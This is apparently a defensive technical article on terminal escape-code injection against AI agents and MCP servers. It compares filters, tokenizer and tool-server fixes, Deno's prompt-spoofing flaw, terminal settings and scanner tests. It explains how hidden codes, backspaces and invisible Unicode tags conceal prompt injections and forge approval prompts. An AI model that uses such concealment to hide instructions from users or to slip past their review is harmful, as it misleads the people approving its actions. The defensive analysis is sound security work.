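An escape code can come from the model or a tool server, but the terminal can execute it only after the application prints it. A filter in the application can therefore cover both routes. Changes to the model or the tool server cover one at most, and the terminal can't distinguish an attacker's codes from the application's own.

### The tokenizer and the tool server

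In the April 2026 revision of CWE-150, MITRE suggests that developers who train a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, keep escape codes out of its vocabulary. They can do this by deleting the codes from the training text or by removing the link between a code and its token number. MITRE rates this defence's effectiveness as "Limited", because a model may still assemble a code from several tokens (garak's vocabulary check has the same limitation). MITRE doesn't expect the change to make answers worse, even answers about terminal colours, presumably because those need only spelled-out codes. The change doesn't block codes in tool output or in the output of programs the model writes.

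A tool server can remove control characters from the web pages and records it passes on. This helps when the sources are malicious but the server is not. A malicious server will leave the codes in, so guarding against one requires a filter between the server and the agent.

In July 2025, Trail of Bits released a beta version of mcp-context-protector, a wrapper that passes messages between an agent and an MCP server. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* explains that the wrapper blocks a new server until the user has reviewed its instructions and tool descriptions, and blocks any tool whose description later changes. During the review, it replaces every ESC byte with the letters "ESC", which makes the codes visible and harmless. This replacement is optional in normal use. Trail of Bits warns that users may tire of reviewing servers that change often, and miss signs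 of an attack.

The option is off by default in the copy of the wrapper's code that Glama hosts. Even when it is on, the wrapper forwards approved tool descriptions unfiltered, though the user has at least seen those with their escape codes visible. Resources, the documents that a server offers for reading, are a bigger gap because the wrapper doesn't filter them either and makes them available before the user has approved the server.

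The same code has a defence that looks accidental. When a tool returns only text, the wrapper encodes the text in a second layer of JSON, which turns an ESC byte into the literal characters `\u001b`. An agent normally decodes only the outer layer, so the terminal displays those characters and executes nothing. This fails if the agent also decodes the inner layer, perhaps to display the result more neatly. It also fails if the tool returns an image with the text, because the wrapper then skips the second layer.

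### Filters in the application

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025), guidance from a software-security nonprofit, tells developers to encode a model's output for its destination. Its examples are web pages and database queries. It doesn't mention terminals, but the rule fits them well.

For terminals, MITRE recommends an allowlist that lets through only printable characters and chosen whitespace. MITRE rates this "High", the best rating it gives any of its advice on language models. Rehberger prefers to keep control characters but show them in caret notation, and published Python and Go functions that do this. Caret notation writes a control character as `^` followed by the character 64 places later in the ASCII table. ESC is character 27, so it becomes `^` followed by character 91, or `^[`. Embrace The Red recommends encoding output by default, with an option to turn on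 real codes for programs that need them.

The filter that Trail of Bits calls simplest replaces every ESC byte with a placeholder and leaves everything else alone.

A harmless string shows how these filters differ:

`\x1b[32mready\x1b[0m \x1b]8;;ADDRESS\x07docs\x1b]8;;\x07 cat\b\b\bdog`

ADDRESS stands for a web address, `\x07` for a bell character and `\b` for a backspace. A terminal that supports links displays "ready docs dog", with "ready" in green and "docs" as a link. The three backspaces move the cursor back over "cat", and "dog" replaces it.

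| Filter | What the user sees | What the terminal still executes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove colour codes only | `ready docs dog` | The link and the backspaces |
| Replace each ESC byte with "ESC" | `ESC[32mreadyESC[0m ESC]8;;ADDRESSdocsESC]8;; dog` | Two bells and the backspaces |
| Caret notation | `^[[32mready^[[0m ^[]8;;ADDRESS^Gdocs^[]8;;^G cat^H^H^Hdog` | Nothing |
| Allowlist of printable characters and newlines | `[32mready[0m ]8;;ADDRESSdocs]8;; catdog` | Nothing |

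Removing only the colour codes leaves the more dangerous parts of the string in place. OpenClaw's original filter had a similar gap because it missed the codes that move the cursor, according to a post by CVE Reports (2026) on DEV Community. Replacing the ESC character disables the link and reveals its address, but "cat" stays hidden. The terminal also beeps twice because the bell characters no longer mark the end of a link code.

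Caret notation and the allowlist both reveal "cat". Caret notation also shows the backspaces that hid it, whereas the allowlist removes them and runs the two words together. A filter that recognises whole sequences gives more readable text than either. Chromium's *ansi-regex*, a copy of a popular search pattern for escape codes, matches an entire link code, including the address, so deleting the matches would leave only "docs". But "cat" would stay hidden, because a backspace isn't an escape code.

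Agents often print a reply piece by piece as it arrives, so a whole-sequence filter that checks each piece separately may also miss a sequence split between two pieces. A filter that checks single characters doesn't have this problem.

MITRE gives newline and carriage return as examples of acceptable whitespace, but a carriage return lets the text after it overwrite the line. An application that has to accept Windows text files, which end each line with a carriage return and a newline, can convert that pair to a newline and reject any other carriage returns.

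### Control characters without ESC

Trail of Bits justifies its simple filter by stating that every escape sequence modern terminals recognise starts with the ESC byte. Even if that were true, the filter would let through backspaces and carriage returns, which are not escape sequences. Leadbeater's script uses only backspaces to show "good" in place of "evil".

Leadbeater still considers ESC filtering a good compromise. On dgl.cx, he recommends it as protection against the bugs that let text run commands, but notes that it does not stop "confusion attacks". The compromise is worse for an agent, because an attacker who confuses the user may get them to approve a harmful command.

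The claim is also wrong for terminals that accept 8-bit control characters, such as 9B, which can stand for ESC [. BASHing data 2 (2025) found that some of these characters still worked in sakura and xfce4-terminal, both built on the VTE library. One of them, NEL, started a new line in the terminal but not in a text editor.

xterm deliberately ignores these characters in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text today, according to a 2015 comment on GNOME Bugzilla. With the older ISO-8859 encodings, xterm, Konsole and PuTTY all treat byte 9B as ESC [. The risk therefore depends on the user's terminal and its settings, which the application usually can't check.

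A filter should decode the text first and then check whole characters, because deleting every 9B byte would damage ordinary text. UTF-8 stores character 9B as the two bytes C2 9B, but the byte 9B also forms part of letters such as Û. MITRE recommends the same order for input in general, and adds that a program shouldn't decode the text again after the check. Otherwise the six harmless characters `\u001b` could pass the filter and then become a real ESC.

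### The loss of colour

Terminal programs often use colour to mark errors or the lines that a change adds and deletes, and developers notice when it disappears. *Fix ANSI escape codes provided in input from being stripped* (mikaelmello, 2024) restored escape codes in a library for command-line prompts after an earlier update had made coloured questions impossible.

Some filters try to keep colours and remove the rest. Kida's *terminal_escape*, part of a small template library, treats colours, bold and underlining as safe and strips codes that move the cursor or make links. But Trail of Bits hid its sentence using only a colour code, so this filter would not stop that attack. Kida also leaves text unchanged if it has no ESC byte, so it would let Leadbeater's script through.

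An agent can avoid most of the loss by cleaning untrusted text first and adding its own colours afterwards. Its headings, warnings and prompts then look normal, and only the tool's colours disappear. That seems a minor loss, since the model can read tool output without colour.

### When the user approves a cleaned copy

Deno's 2023 fix for forged permission prompts introduced a new flaw. Deno stripped escape sequences from the text it showed in the prompt, but still used the original text when it granted the permission. Julia's *Deno's `deno_runtime` vulnerable to interactive permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI stripping* describes a script that asks to read a file. The prompt shows the path as `/tmp/hellotc/hosts`, but a user who agrees gives the script access to `/etc/hosts`.

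The attacker's path was `/tmp/hello<ESC>[/../../etc/hosts`, where `<ESC>` is the escape character. A CSI sequence can contain dots and slashes, and a letter ends it. The filter therefore deleted everything from ESC to the "e" of "etc", including the two steps up, and left the harmless-looking `/tmp/hellotc/hosts`. Deno still followed the original path to `/etc/hosts`.

This flaw matches the first observed example in MITRE's CWE-150. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-27936*, it affects versions from 1.32.1 until the fix in 1.41.0. GitHub rated its potential impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, a much more severe rating than OpenClaw's misleading prompt received.

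The fix was to show the control characters instead of deleting them. Deno (2024) explained in the commit message that stripping had kept users from seeing the full filename. In later code, Deno prints each control character spelled out in bold white on red. The highlighting also solves a small problem with caret notation, where a real ESC looks the same as a typed caret and bracket.

Deno also discards any waiting keyboard input before it shows the prompt, so text that arrived earlier, such as a terminal's reply to an escape sequence, can't be taken as the user's answer. It rejects any request longer than 10 kilobytes, because a very long message may be an attempt to hide what the script is requesting.

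An allowlist that deletes characters could cause the same mismatch as Deno's first fix, even though MITRE rates allowlists "High". In an approval prompt, the application should show the control characters or refuse the request, as Claude Code now does for shell commands in skills. Legitimate filenames and commands rarely contain an ESC byte, so refusing should cause little disruption.

### Instructions that survive cleaning

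Filtering escape codes gives users who read the output a chance to notice a prompt injection, but it doesn't make the model less likely to obey it. In the Trail of Bits test, filtering would have made the sentence about Python downloads visible to the user, but the model would still have read it.

Keeping the model from following injected instructions takes a different defence. The wrapper mcp-context-protector lets users have a separate program check tool output for prompt injection and quarantine anything suspicious until the user releases it. It doesn't have access to the whole conversation, so it can't check whether a tool call fits what the user asked for.

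An attacker can also hide text without control characters. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, found that only one of eight techniques, the use of invisible Unicode tag characters, evaded both a text-matching filter and human review. Unicode classes these as formatting characters, so Deno's prompt, which highlights only control characters, would not reveal them. Whether an allowlist stops them depends on how it defines "printable". Python's `isprintable` function rejects them, but it also rejects the invisible joiners that Persian text and some emoji need.

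### Settings in the terminal

A terminal can block its most dangerous features, such as clipboard access, even when an application prints everything unfiltered. Warp now denies clipboard access by default, and Debian's copy of the release notes for another emulator, foot, lists a setting that partly or completely blocks OSC 52, the escape sequence used for clipboard access. Blocking only clipboard reads is a reasonable compromise. It protects copied passwords and still lets people copy text from a remote machine, but an attacker could replace what they are about to paste.

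Some terminals guard against that when the user pastes. David Leadbeater (2023) praised two of them in a mailing-list post. rxvt-unicode asks for confirmation when pasted text contains control characters, including newlines, and offers to strip them. Windows Terminal removes control characters other than whitespace. It also asks before pasting a newline, unless the shell has switched on bracketed paste, a mode that marks pasted text so the shell doesn't run it at once. These checks stop a planted command from running immediately, but they don't catch a swapped wallet address, because it contains no control characters or newlines.

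Running the agent inside tmux can help too, because tmux interprets the codes itself and draws the result on the real terminal. Since version 3.3, it has blocked by default the sequence that passes codes straight through. Leadbeater calls this "some protection". Text can still mislead the user, because tmux draws white letters and moves the cursor like any other emulator.

Users can check their terminal for known bugs with vt-houdini, Leadbeater's testing tool. etbe's *Terminal Emulator Security* reports that the versions of Kitty and Konsole in Debian Trixie passed in January 2026. A terminal that passes is less likely to let displayed text run commands, but the tests don't cover deceptive uses of working features. etbe concludes that terminal security has no good general solution.

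### Testing a server's raw output

Someone who inspects a server's output in an ordinary terminal may miss the escape codes in it. Bright Security's *Detecting ANSI Escape Sequence Injection in MCP Servers with DAST* describes an automated test that examines the raw bytes instead. Bright Security sells the scanner and gives no figures for how many flaws it finds or misses.

The scanner gives a server's tools the address of a test page that contains escape codes, a fixed instruction and a unique marker. It then checks the parts of the reply that a model would read, and reports a flaw only if an escape byte, the instruction and the marker all appear in the same field. This should limit false alarms. The test pages use several methods of hiding text because a server might remove one kind of code and pass on another.

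A second version of the test looks for stored attacks, in which a server saves hostile text and returns it later, possibly to another user. The scanner first sends a different harmless marker through each input and searches the server's replies to find where each marker appears. It then sends the hostile text through the inputs that lead to a field the model reads. An attacker's comment might enter through an ordinary web form and reach the agent through an MCP tool, and testing only the form or only the tool would miss the connection.

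The test flags only output that contains an escape byte, so it should miss text hidden only with backspaces. It also doesn't check tool descriptions or error messages, though an agent may well print the latter. A server that tests positive may still be working correctly, since a tool for reading files exactly as they are has good reason to return every byte. In that case, the agent that prints the output needs the filter.
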